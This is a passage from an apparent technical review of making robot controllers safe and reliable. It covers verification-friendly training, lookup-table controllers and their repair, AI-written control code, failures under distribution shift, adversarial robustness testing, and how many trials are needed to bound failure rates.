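where Q is the predicted future reward, w is the width of the set of commands, and η sets how much the width matters. A narrow set means that sensor errors have little effect on the command. It also means that less error builds up when a reachability program follows the robot from one period to the next.

In the braking controller, the command rises from full braking to full acceleration as the gap grows by 0.2 m. Halfway up this slope, a distance error of up to 0.02 m can shift the command by up to 0.1 m/s² in either direction. If the slope extended over 1 m, the same error would shift the command at most a fifth as far, but the robot would be slower to speed up.

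ARCH-COMP 2026 included a pair of controllers that shows the benefit. A simulated robot has six seconds to reach a goal about 4 m away without touching a square obstacle on the way. Both controllers have two layers of 64 neurons, but one learned by standard reinforcement learning and the other by training on sets. Sasaki and colleagues report these times for the proofs:

| Tool | Standard training | Training on sets |
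|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s | 22 s |
| JuliaReach | No proof | 7.6 s |

CORA proved both controllers safe, but the standard one was harder to verify. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting set into 640 pieces for the standard controller, compared with 25 for the other.

In their own experiments, Wendl and colleagues could verify controllers trained on sets for sensor errors up to nine times as large as they could for controllers trained by other methods. The simpler version of the method took less than twice as long as standard training, and a version that also passes sets through the network that predicts rewards took four to five times as long. The controllers trained on sets were more cautious, and a simulated drone took longer to reach its target height. They could also do worse than standard controllers when sensor errors were small or absent.

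Training on sets does not prove anything by itself, so engineers still have to verify the finished network. No existing tool can do this for the walking robots in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Training on sets also does not make the network easier to interpret.

### Controllers made of lookup tables

Kresse and Lampert (2025), in *Differentiable Weightless Controllers*, replace the network with a Boolean circuit, in which every signal is 0 or 1. The circuit compares each sensor reading with 63 thresholds. With only three thresholds, at 1, 2 and 3 m, a distance of 2.4 m would become 1, 1, 0. These bits go to a layer of 1,024 lookup tables. Each table takes six bits and stores a 0 or 1 for each of the 64 possible combinations. A second layer of tables processes the outputs of the first. For each motor, the circuit then counts how many tables in a group from the second layer output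 1 and converts the count into a command.

Reinforcement learning normally relies on small changes to the weights, but a stored bit can only flip. Kresse and Lampert solve this problem with an estimate that compares the answers a table stores for different inputs. Training also chooses which six bits each table receives.

The circuits matched ordinary networks on four of five simulated robots. On the humanoid, for example, the typical total reward was 6,100 for the circuit and 6,200 for the network. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the circuit ran more slowly than the network and earned 7,500 against 11,500. A circuit with finer thresholds and 16 times as many tables reached 10,300.

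An engineer can see at once which readings the tables use. On the humanoid, about 100 of the 376 readings have no connection to any table, so they cannot affect the commands. This guarantee is useful because if the green dots in Breakout had no connections, the controller could not rely on them as the Breakout network did. But the two layers store 131,072 bits, and nobody can read the reasons for the robot's behaviour from those bits any better than from a network's weights. The circuit's greater advantage is that engineers can verify and repair it.

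### Repairing a circuit where the proof fails

The thresholds divide the state space into boxes, and the circuit issues a single command throughout each box. A reachability program can therefore look up the command instead of computing bounds on it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses this in ReachECO, a program that changes individual commands until the closed loop passes verification.

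The difficulty is finding which commands to change. The braking robot that approaches at 3 m/s is already braking fully when it hits the worker, so the mistake lies earlier, when it kept speeding up inside its 9 m stopping distance. ReachECO finds such mistakes by working backwards:

1. It computes the reachable set one control period at a time, splitting it at the boundaries between cells.
2. When part of the set leads to an unsafe state, it looks for a different command that would keep the robot safe.
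3. If there is none, it goes back one period and looks for commands that keep the robot safe for one period longer. It can also record states from which it has shown that no available command will help, so that it can avoid them later.
4. Once it has a solution for every failure, it searches for a single command per cell that satisfies all of them and stays close to the original. If the solutions conflict, it goes back further.
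5. It adds the corrections to the circuit and resumes verification from the earliest period they affect.

If the reachable set stops expanding, the robot is safe indefinitely. Otherwise, ReachECO proves safety for a fixed number of periods or reports that it could not find a repair. The repair leaves the circuit's output unchanged outside the corrected cells, whereas retraining can change a controller's behaviour anywhere.

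Kresse and colleagues proved that any controller ReachECO returns is safe in the model for the stated time. They also proved that the program finishes if the numbers of cells, commands and periods are finite. Finally, they proved that it finds a repair whenever one exists among the commands it tries, as long as its over-approximations are tight enough to confirm the repair and the search for compatible commands does not time out.

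The first of ReachECO's three test systems is a car that must not hit a slower car ahead. ReachECO repaired all five controllers, taking about 19 seconds each and changing roughly 13% of the cells, and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward also rose, from 2,434 to 3,861. Retraining with the same definition of a collision produced no controller that was safe in every simulated run.

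Another test replaced the network in ARCH-COMP's docking benchmark with three circuits. ReachECO proved that all three stay safe until docking. The circuit with the most unsafe behaviour needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total.

The last system, a car, showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification found a possible violation after three periods. ReachECO repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. The car almost never enters some of these cells, so the changes may have fixed rare failures that the simulations missed, or they may have been needed only because the over-approximation was too large.

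These systems have only a few state variables. With 63 thresholds per reading, four readings create about 17 million cells and twelve create about 5 × 10²¹. ReachECO examines only the cells that the reachable set enters, but the number of those cells also grows quickly. Circuits can already make a simulated humanoid walk, but nobody has shown that this kind of repair would work for a humanoid's controller.

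### Control code written by AI agents

People gave up writing some controllers by hand because it was too difficult, but AI agents can now do much of this work. *ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave three AI models, Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5, an hour per session to write a controller as a single Python file. The rules prohibited neural networks and gradient-based learning. A separate program ran each controller from starting conditions the agent had not seen and required it to succeed at least 90% of the time. The benchmark has 44 tasks on 13 simulated systems, and the researchers ran 330 sessions.

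The table shows how many sessions succeeded on three MuJoCo robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker that moves in a plane, and a humanoid. A controller matched a network trained by reinforcement learning if it covered a set distance and earned at least 90% of the network's reward. The changes in physics were a heavier torso, less friction, weaker motors and stronger gravity.

| Task | Hopper | Walker | Humanoid |
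|---|---|---|---|
| Move forward 3 m | 8 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Move forward 3 m despite changes in physics | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Match the network | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

The best programs earned 98% of the network's reward on the hopper, 112% on the walker and 113% on the humanoid. A developer needs only one good controller and can run more sessions, so the low success rates are less of a problem.

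Matching the network's reward did not make the programs robust. All three humanoid programs that matched it failed when the motors were 20% weaker. When the task required robustness as well as high reward, two of nine sessions succeeded, while a network trained with varied physics and pushes did not. Under pushes of 100 newtons, however, a network trained with pushes, noise and delays succeeded in 95% of runs, compared with 67.5% for the best program.

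Wei and colleagues describe the controllers as programs of tens to hundreds of lines that an engineer can read. That description is plausible for the humanoid because its successful programs use published methods. One method, SIMBICON, moves the legs through a cycle of target poses and adjusts the swinging leg to keep the body balanced. An engineer who knows the method can find the part of the program that responds to a stumble.

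It is less plausible for the hopper and the walker. Most of the programs that matched the network on these tasks multiply the sensor readings by a table of numbers, which the agent found by automatic search. Nobody can explain why one of these numbers is 0.7 instead of 0.3, so they are as opaque as a network's weights, though there are fewer of them. Prohibiting neural networks therefore does not guarantee a readable controller. These programs also failed under nearly every change in physics.

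The researchers used a language model to classify the method in each file, but they did not test readability on engineers. In a better test, engineers would predict what the robot does when a motor weakens, or find a fault planted in the code.

Code may also become harder to read if AI agents write it only for performance. In *ArtifactArena* by Tiwary, Mayo and colleagues (2026), AI models design simulated robots that try to push each other off a platform, and write Python code to control them. Their instructions are to aim for a high win rate rather than simplicity, and the code can use more than 50 kinds of information, remember earlier events and switch between modes. Such a program could grow as long as the C++ code that Figure replaced with a neural network. A manufacturer that wants readable code would have to require it and check that engineers understand the result.

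Readable code is not necessarily easy to verify. For simple systems such as a pendulum, the agents used textbook methods with proofs for idealised models. For walking, the existing proofs cover particular gaits on simplified robots, but not SIMBICON or the tables of numbers found by search. ControlHarbor did not require proofs and tested controllers only in simulation.

### Cameras, contact and the cost of readability

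The main objection to readable controllers is that they cannot handle camera images or delicate contact. A small colour image contains about 150,000 numbers, and no single number shows whether a worker is present, so a decision tree that compares one number at a time with a threshold would be useless. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) fits trees and formulas to networks that play two Atari games. One of its formulas for Ms. Pac-Man is a weighted sum of eight inputs, with weights as small as 0.0000129. The sum is easy to calculate, but it explains the player's moves only to someone who knows what the inputs measure, and the controller still needs a way to extract them from the screen.

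Engineers can split the controller into a network that locates the worker in the image and a short program that decides when to brake. They can then read the program and prove that it brakes in time if the network reports the worker's position accurately. But the proof does not cover cases where the network fails to detect the worker.

Contact is difficult to program because nobody has simple equations for how a towel folds or when a box starts to slip, so a programmer has no rule to write down. Wei and colleagues describe a system in which a language model operates a robot by writing Python code that calls ready-made tools for vision and movement. Most of its remaining failures are slipped grasps, which originate in the tools, not in the code the model writes. Flexible machinery alone is less of an obstacle. In a separate test with a simulated soft arm driven by air pressure, all 27 sessions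 produced a working controller, but the arm did not have to grasp anything.

For robots whose state can be described by a short list of numbers, the evidence supports Rudin's advice to try an interpretable model first. The best readable programs for the humanoid earned more reward than the network they were compared with. Kresse and Lampert report that trees have also worked for robots as complex as HalfCheetah, although it is unclear whether methods that train a tree directly can handle systems with many variables. These comparisons come from simulation, and none involves a robot that uses a camera to pick up unfamiliar objects, which is much of the work in a warehouse. The claim that a black box is never necessary remains untested for that kind of work.

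## Failure under new conditions and deliberate attack

A controller's training score describes its behaviour only in the conditions that training included. The ControlHarbor humanoid programs that matched a trained network, for example, failed with weaker motors. Researchers call such a difference between training and use a distribution shift. Its cost is the generalisation gap,

J_train(π) − J_new(π)

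where J_train is the expected reward of the controller π in the training conditions and J_new is its expected reward in the new ones. Engineers often compare success rates instead.

A controller trained in a simulator meets new conditions in the physical world. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the resulting gap in performance from the mismatch between the simulator and the world. No simulator matches the world exactly, but a controller can still transfer well if it tolerates the differences.

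The gap is hard to predict even for closely related tasks. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for a robot arm in simulation, copied each into a network that works from camera images, and ran these networks on a real arm without further training.

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
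|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg | 55% | 85% |
| Screw in a table leg | 44% | 56% |
| Insert a drawer | 84% | 15% |

The task with the best score in simulation had the worst score on the real arm. The other two tasks went better on the real arm than in simulation, perhaps because lighting, backgrounds and camera positions varied more in the simulator than in the laboratory.

### States that training never reaches

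A controller's actions determine which states it encounters. In imitation learning, the training data come from a skilled person who seldom makes mistakes, so the data contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how small deviations then accumulate and carry the robot into unfamiliar states, where it makes more mistakes.

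Suppose a controller has a 0.001 probability of making a mistake at each step and, in the worst case, gets every step after its first mistake wrong too. Over 100 steps, the expected number of wrong steps is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or 5. If the controller recovered immediately after each mistake, the number would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps roughly quadruples the worst case, to 20.

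Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the controller makes its own mistakes in training and can learn to correct them. But the controller still learns only from states it reaches. Yin and colleagues found that ordinary training on long tasks keeps returning to a narrow range of situations. They therefore started simulated training runs in four kinds of state: the arm away from the object, the gripper close to it, the object in the gripper, and the object almost in place. The resulting controllers, which received exact positions instead of images, succeeded in 90% to 95% of simulated runs. Forces that disturbed the starting state hardly affected them, while controllers trained with the help of demonstrations quickly got worse.

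### Equal rewards, different behaviour

Suppose engineers had trained the braking robot only at speeds close to 1 m/s. A network that brakes when the worker is 2 m away would avoid the worker just as reliably as one that brakes when the worker is two seconds away, so both might earn the same reward. At 1.9 m/s the robot needs 3.61 m to stop, so a robot that brakes at 2 m would hit the worker.

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) tested 16 networks that balance a pole on a cart. The networks differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the chance events of training. All 16 earned high rewards on a platform extending 2.4 units either side of the centre. The researchers then shifted the platform to one side, made it much longer, and started the cart at its new middle. The physics was the same, but the position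 reading took values that had never occurred in training. Only five networks still earned high rewards.

Results on physical robots vary similarly. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) reports tests of imitation-trained controllers on a cheap robot arm. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and another in none. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed succeeded in 3 and the second in 7, but when the researchers retested the second seed's network six days later, it succeeded in only 2. With ten attempts per test, some of this variation is luck, and a single good result is weak evidence about the training method or even about that network.

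Choosing among versions of a controller from one training run is no easier. *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer* (2025), which studies a walking humanoid, describes how training keeps producing new versions after the reward levels off. Engineers usually try several high-scoring versions on the robot and keep one that works.

### What simulators get wrong

Contact causes much of the sim-to-real gap. Real surfaces deform, and friction changes with speed, but simulators usually treat contact as a few points with a simple friction law because this takes less computation. Aljalbout and colleagues also list other causes, including joints that bend or have play in them, parts that wear, and batteries whose voltage drops under load, which leaves the motors weakest when the robot needs to move quickly. Simulated people are even less realistic, and typically follow fixed patterns with a few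 basic reactions.

Small errors matter when a controller works close to its limits. At 1.9 m/s, the braking robot starts full braking 3.80 m from the worker and needs 3.61 m to stop, which leaves 0.19 m. If commands take 0.15 s to reach the motors, the robot travels almost 0.29 m before it starts to brake, and it hits the worker. A simulator that omits the delay would show the robot stopping in time.

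Controllers can also learn to earn reward by exploiting a simulator's errors. *LoComposition* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that trained without limits on its movements. It exploited the simulated physics to cross the terrain, using motions unsuitable for the real machine. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites navigation controllers that learned shortcuts through places where no real robot could drive. It also cites a finding that controllers trained in less detailed simulation can transfer better to real robots. One plausible reason is that a simpler simulator has fewer false details to exploit.

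### Rewards earned through the wrong cue

Better physics would not help a controller that had learned to pursue the wrong thing. Early evidence came from video games, where researchers can generate new levels at will. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Networks trained on few levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and it took as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In another test, networks that always played the levels in the same order became competent at the first several, but when tested in a random order, they proved to have learned almost nothing general.

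In the Procgen game CoinRun, the player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin. The networks still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that a controller keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its reward was meant to teach.

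Generating more levels would not have prevented this failure, because "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every level. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the networks missed it far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for a network to find it anywhere.

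Langosco and colleagues also trained a network to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered. A warehouse robot could face the same ambiguity if every fragile parcel in its training had a red label.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes a repair in which a network continued learning on levels where the coin was in a different place, without any reward information from those levels. This repair requires experience of the new conditions, which a manufacturer may not have before deployment.

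### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies the lesson of the 2% to physics. Instead of trying to match the world exactly, engineers vary the simulator:

1. They choose properties such as friction and mass, and a range for each.
2. At the start of each simulated run, the program draws a value for every property.
3. The controller attempts the task without receiving these values.
4. The training algorithm updates the weights using all the runs, so the controller earns a high average only if it copes with most of the range.

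Training maximises E_p[J_p(π)], where p is one set of drawn values. Because this is an average, a controller can score well and still fail on a rare combination of values.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives typical ranges for a humanoid 1.8 m tall and weighing about 100 kg.

| Property | Range in training |
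|---|---|
| Floor friction | 60% to 140% of normal |
| Mass of each body part | 60% to 140% of normal |
| Centre of mass | shifted by up to 3 cm |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% of normal |
| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 10 ms |
| Sudden push | changes the speed by up to 0.5 m/s |

The program simulated 4,096 robots at once and collected the equivalent of about three months of continuous walking. The trained controllers then made the real robot walk without further training, including on an uneven, slippery laboratory floor.

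Randomisation covers only the properties that engineers can change in the simulator. To test this limit, Cha and colleagues added springs to the simulated joints after training the controllers without them. They compared standard randomisation with two alternatives. One applies random forces to the joints during training. The other, their own method, creates a small neural network with random weights for each run and uses it to compute extra joint torques from the robot's state. These disturbances depend on what the robot is doing, as real errors do. The table gives average speeds at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s.

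| Training method | Normal joints | Extreme damping and friction | Added springs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard randomisation | 0.42 m/s | 0.17 m/s | 0.00 m/s |
| Random forces | 0.72 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| Random networks | 0.83 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

The real robot fell on a soft gym mat 6 cm thick with every controller trained with standard randomisation and with some trained on random forces. It crossed the mat with every controller trained on random networks. The researchers were testing their own method, and the springs still cut its speed by more than half. But the failures of standard randomisation are informative because the same controllers had walked well on the laboratory floor.

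*On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) found that widening the randomisation ranges makes a controller more cautious and limits its performance.

### Adapting during operation

A controller can avoid some of this caution by working out which conditions it is in. Its weights stay fixed, but it has a memory of recent sensor readings and commands. If the braking robot commands 0.5 m/s² of braking for 0.1 s, its speed should fall by 0.05 m/s. If the speed falls by only 0.025 m/s, the floor is probably wet.

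The humanoid's controller does this with a second network, called an encoder:

1. The encoder reads the joint angles, body tilt and other measurements at each step and updates its memory.
2. It compresses the memory into 24 numbers.
3. During training, a decoder tries to reconstruct facts that only the simulator knows, such as the robot's true speed, the foot contacts and the shape of the ground. Its errors train the encoder to keep the relevant information.
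4. The controller receives the 24 numbers along with the current readings and learns to use both.

The encoder keeps running on the real robot, so a heavier load or a slippery floor can change the commands within a few steps, even though the network's weights stay fixed.

Adaptation works only if the robot detects the new conditions while it still has time to act. On the wet floor, the braking robot that approaches at 1.5 m/s starts to brake too late to stop. When it detects that its brakes are weak, it is already braking as hard as it can. It would have to test its brakes earlier, or drive more slowly until it had. The encoder also learns only from simulated conditions. Cha and colleagues describe the same encoder for all the training methods they compare, and it did not keep the robots from falling on the mat.

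### Searching for a push that topples the robot

Robots have become better at recovering from pushes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ADP*, trained a humanoid to keep its balance using movements and contact forces similar to those in a set of computed examples. At an 80% survival rate, it withstood pushes 16.7% stronger than it did with the best earlier method they tested. But a robot that survives most pushes may still have a weakness that random tests miss.

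Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for such weaknesses by training a second network to make a four-legged robot fall. This network observes the robot and chooses a disturbance at every step. It loses a point for each step the robot stays up and gains reward for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the motors. The researchers limited the size of the disturbances and penalised abrupt changes so that the attacks would resemble real errors and pushes.

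They first attacked a simple walking controller in simulation, with pushes of up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and the same sideways. Four standard tests with random pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, while the attacking network toppled the robot every time. They also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple it, using joysticks to push the robot and alter its steering commands. Only three succeeded, and the fastest needed 4.0 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 for an attacking network under similar restrictions.

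The next target was a controller from a team that had won a competition in underground terrain. It had been trained with randomisation, had a memory, and rarely failed in the field. This time the attacking network could alter the steering commands by up to 0.5 m/s and the robot's estimate of its own orientation by up to 3° about each axis. The robot lost its balance on flat ground, in simulation and in reality. It stayed up when the orientation errors were limited to 2°.

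An error of 3° is realistic, because the researchers measured errors of almost that size during normal indoor walking and expect larger ones on rough ground. A fall still requires the errors and commands to change in a particular sequence, which may be rare without an attacker. The experiment shows that the robot can fall even when its errors stay within their normal range, but doesn't estimate how often it would.

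Within the limits, the attacking network could topple this robot by altering any two of the orientation estimate, the commands and the forces on its feet, but not by altering only one. A test programme that varies one condition at a time would therefore have missed all of these falls. In simulation with stairs, the attacking network first turned the robot towards an edge and then made it fall.

The effect of the attack also depends on how the attacking network is rewarded. When the researchers rewarded it only for lowering the controller's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. The controller's reward consists largely of terms for speed and smoothness, so the robot can score low without failing dangerously.

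Shi and colleagues then retrained the controller with attacks in 5% of the simulated runs. New attacking networks did not topple it, even with orientation errors of up to 5°, and it followed speed commands about as accurately as before. Such retraining protects only against the kinds of attack it includes. In an earlier experiment, the researchers had retrained the simple controller against pushes towards one side, and a new attacking network made it fall by pushing towards the other.

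*Keep on Going* (2025) concentrates attacks on the moments when a humanoid robot is most vulnerable. These attacks defeated controllers trained with domain randomisation. Training against them made the robots more robust and less overcautious than training against constant attacks did. However, controllers trained against strong disturbances performed worse when disturbances were weak.

### Attacks by people

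An attacker can also exploit these weaknesses. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) shows that small, calculated changes to the sensor readings of a simulated four-legged robot can disturb its gait until the robot collapses. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker without access to the controller's weights can build a substitute from recordings of its behaviour and use it to plan the changes. Training the controller on attacks gave inconsistent protection.

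An attacker who can access the robot's software has easier options. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) reports a contest in which some automated agents wrote attacks on a humanoid and others wrote defences. The attacks, which included false sensor readings and competing motor commands, disrupted 30 of 40 missions when the robot had no defences. When the defences were tested against the attacks that had worked, the robot reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs. Each side often adapted when the other improved.

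Training cannot protect a robot from an attacker who overwrites its controller's commands. Manufacturers have to prevent this with ordinary computer security, such as checks on who sent each message. Proofs about the closed loop also do not hold during such an attack, because they assume that the robot executes the controller's commands.

### Choosing networks that agree

If training produces some networks that generalise and others that don't, engineers can try to pick the good ones before deployment. Amir and colleagues based a method on the idea that networks are likely to agree where they are right, because there are many ways to be wrong. For two networks N₁ and N₂ and a set of inputs X that includes the new conditions, they define the disagreement as the largest difference between the outputs:

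D(N₁, N₂) = max |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over all x in X

Both braking networks from the earlier example speed the robot up when it is 3 m away and moving at 1 m/s. At 3 m and 1.9 m/s, the network with the two-second gap commands −0.5 m/s² and the one with the fixed gap commands +0.5 m/s². This difference of 1.0 m/s² is the largest possible.

The method has four steps:

1. Engineers train several networks with different seeds and keep those with high rewards.
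2. For each pair, a verifier checks whether any input in X makes the outputs differ by more than some amount. Repeating this with larger or smaller amounts narrows down D.
3. Each network's score is its average disagreement with the others.
4. The engineers discard the quarter with the highest scores and repeat step 3 until the remaining scores are similar.

For the cart and pole, the method reduced the 16 networks to three, all among the five that worked on the longer platform. The researchers also tried it on Aurora, a controller that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Nine of 16 networks with high training rewards failed when connections lost many packets, and the method removed all nine. Using gradients instead of a verifier to search for disagreements worked less well, because the search often missed the largest disagreements and so kept poor networks.

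The verifier measures disagreement rigorously, but the method still assumes that networks that agree will behave well. In CoinRun, networks trained with different seeds all learned to run to the end of the level, so choosing the ones that agree would not have helped. If every braking network had learned the fixed gap, they would all agree and all hit the worker. The method can detect errors peculiar to one training run, but not a flaw in the training conditions that causes the same error in every network. It also needs a verifier that can analyse two networks at once, which rules out the large models that work from camera images.

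### Large robot models

Vision-language-action models are trained on far more varied data than these small networks, but many have proved fragile too. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models or variants on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which an arm handles household objects. The tests changed one aspect at a time, such as the camera position, the arm's starting pose or the lighting.

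Two newer models have since been evaluated on the same tests. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports results for ABot-M0, and *ΔWAM* (2026) introduces a model that also learns to predict how its actions change the scene. The table gives success rates.

| Model | Training | Original | Camera moved | New starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (2025 test) | Imitation | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT (2025 test) | Imitation | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% |
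| RIPT-VLA (2025 test) | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% |
| ABot-M0 (2026 test) | Imitation | 96.8% | 65.7% | 60.8% |
| ΔWAM (2026 test) | Imitation | 98.2% | 60.9% | 96.2% |

Fei and colleagues found a pattern similar to goal misgeneralisation. Extra objects on the table had little effect on several of the models, but moving the target object disrupted them, which suggests that they had learned to reach for a location rather than an object. When the instruction named a different object, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the original object.

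Reinforcement learning made RIPT-VLA no more robust than OpenVLA-OFT, but it can improve robustness. Liu and colleagues took OpenVLA, a model pretrained by imitation, and compared further imitation with reinforcement learning on a simulated pick-and-place task. Training varied the tables, objects and positions. In tests under new conditions, reinforcement learning did much better than further imitation when objects or the arm started in new positions or an object moved during the task. It did moderately better with unfamiliar objects and instructions, and about the same when appearances changed. This makes sense, since trial and error teaches a robot to correct its movements but doesn't show it new kinds of images.

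*π_RL* (2025) found that gains from reinforcement learning carried over to changed surroundings but not clearly to different tasks. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning requires far more resources than imitation.

### Whether scale and varied data will close the gap

Many robotics companies expect larger models and more varied data to solve these problems, and good evidence supports them. Larger networks generalised better in Procgen. Yin and colleagues found that their camera-based controllers kept improving up to 80,000 simulated demonstrations, the most their resources allowed. Figure's robots did far better in unfamiliar homes with data on human behaviour than without it. On LIBERO-Plus, ΔWAM succeeded in 87.8% of all changed conditions and π0.5 in 85.7%. A changed starting pose, which had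 made π0 fail almost completely, lowered ΔWAM's success rate by only two percentage points.

But progress is uneven. ΔWAM failed in about four of ten runs with a moved camera, and its best competitor succeeded in only 75.8%. Developers can also prepare for the seven kinds of change known to be in LIBERO-Plus, so a rising score may overstate progress on other kinds. These results also come from simulation. *MESA* (2026), another simulated benchmark, ranks training methods in roughly the same order as tests on real robots do. But models trained on real robots and run in its simulator without further training succeeded too rarely to rank. *RoboColosseum* (2026) proposes a more direct check, testing models on physical robots at several sites without training them for the particular task.

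The amount of training data matters less than whether the data separates the right cue from the wrong one. Networks trained on thousands of CoinRun levels learned to run past the coin, and changing a few of those levels largely corrected this. An extra camera can help in the same way. When the outside camera was moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 59.7% of runs, while a version without a wrist camera succeeded in only 16.8%.

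Engineers can apply this lesson most easily in a warehouse aisle, where they can measure the floor, lighting and loads and vary each in training. They can't list everything that might vary in a home, so they hope that a model trained on enough homes will learn what to ignore in a new one. Figure's robots, which completed 56% of their household trials, have not yet learned to do this.

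## What testing can and cannot show

An engineer can test a controller by running it many times and counting the failures, without reading its weights or writing down the robot's physics. This works even for the large camera-based models that verifiers cannot analyse. But ruling out a rare failure takes a very large number of trials.

### Bounding a failure rate

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of its runs. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability drops to 5%:

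(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than this bound, a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A single failure in 100 trials raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%.

The same calculation works for hours of operation. Machine-safety standards grade protective functions, such as emergency stops, by their dangerous failures per hour. To show with 95% confidence that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, a manufacturer needs about three million hours without one. A single robot running nonstop would take over 340 years. In a fleet of 1,000, each robot would need to run for 3,000 hours, or more than a year of daily eight-hour shifts. If one dangerous failure occurred during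 testing, the total would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but robot trials often affect one another. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has the robot do one job after another without a reset, so each job depends on what earlier jobs left behind. It recommends treating a whole run as one observation or correcting for the dependence. For example, if results within a run have a correlation of 0.5, ten runs of ten jobs each estimate the average success rate only as precisely as 100/(1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 18, independent jobs would. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that shared equipment and operators can also make trials correlated. A fleet of 1,000 robots that spends a dry summer in one building has the same problem, since none of the robots are tested on a wet floor.

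The controller must also stay the same throughout the test, because retraining resets the count of hours to zero. If a company updates its network every month, 1,000 robots working day and night collect about 720,000 hours per version. Even if a version never fails in that time, the upper bound on its failure rate can't fall below about four per million hours. Engineers may have good reasons to think a new version is at least as safe as the old one, but they need separate evidence for this.

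*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from Toyota Research Institute, reports 1,800 trials of imitation-trained controllers on real robot arms. After the trials, the researchers discovered that a programming error had scaled some of the training data wrongly. Repeating the physical tests with corrected controllers would have cost too much, so they ran a smaller check in simulation.

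Finally, the trials must be a random sample of real use. A hundred runs without a failure on dry floors put an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate there, but they provide no bound for wet floors.

### How many trials researchers run

Most published tests of robot controllers are far too small to support claims about reliability. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) surveyed 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically ran 10 to 20 trials per condition. None reported confidence intervals, the ranges of true success rates compatible with the results.

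According to *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a controller that succeeds in ten out of ten trials could have a true success rate anywhere from 72% to 100%. For seven successes the range is 40% to 89%, and for two it is 6% to 51%. The last two ranges overlap, so the robot arm whose score dropped from 7 to 2 out of 10 in six days may not have changed at all. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for conclusions about single tasks. Going from ten trials to 100 narrows the uncertainty near a 50% success rate from about 30 percentage points either way to about 10.

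Comparing two controllers takes even more trials. According to *Physical AI*, a test needs about 356 trials of each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. It also cites an audit which found that many reported improvements on the simulated LIBERO tasks are not statistically significant. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, quotes the Toyota team's warning of a "significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise".

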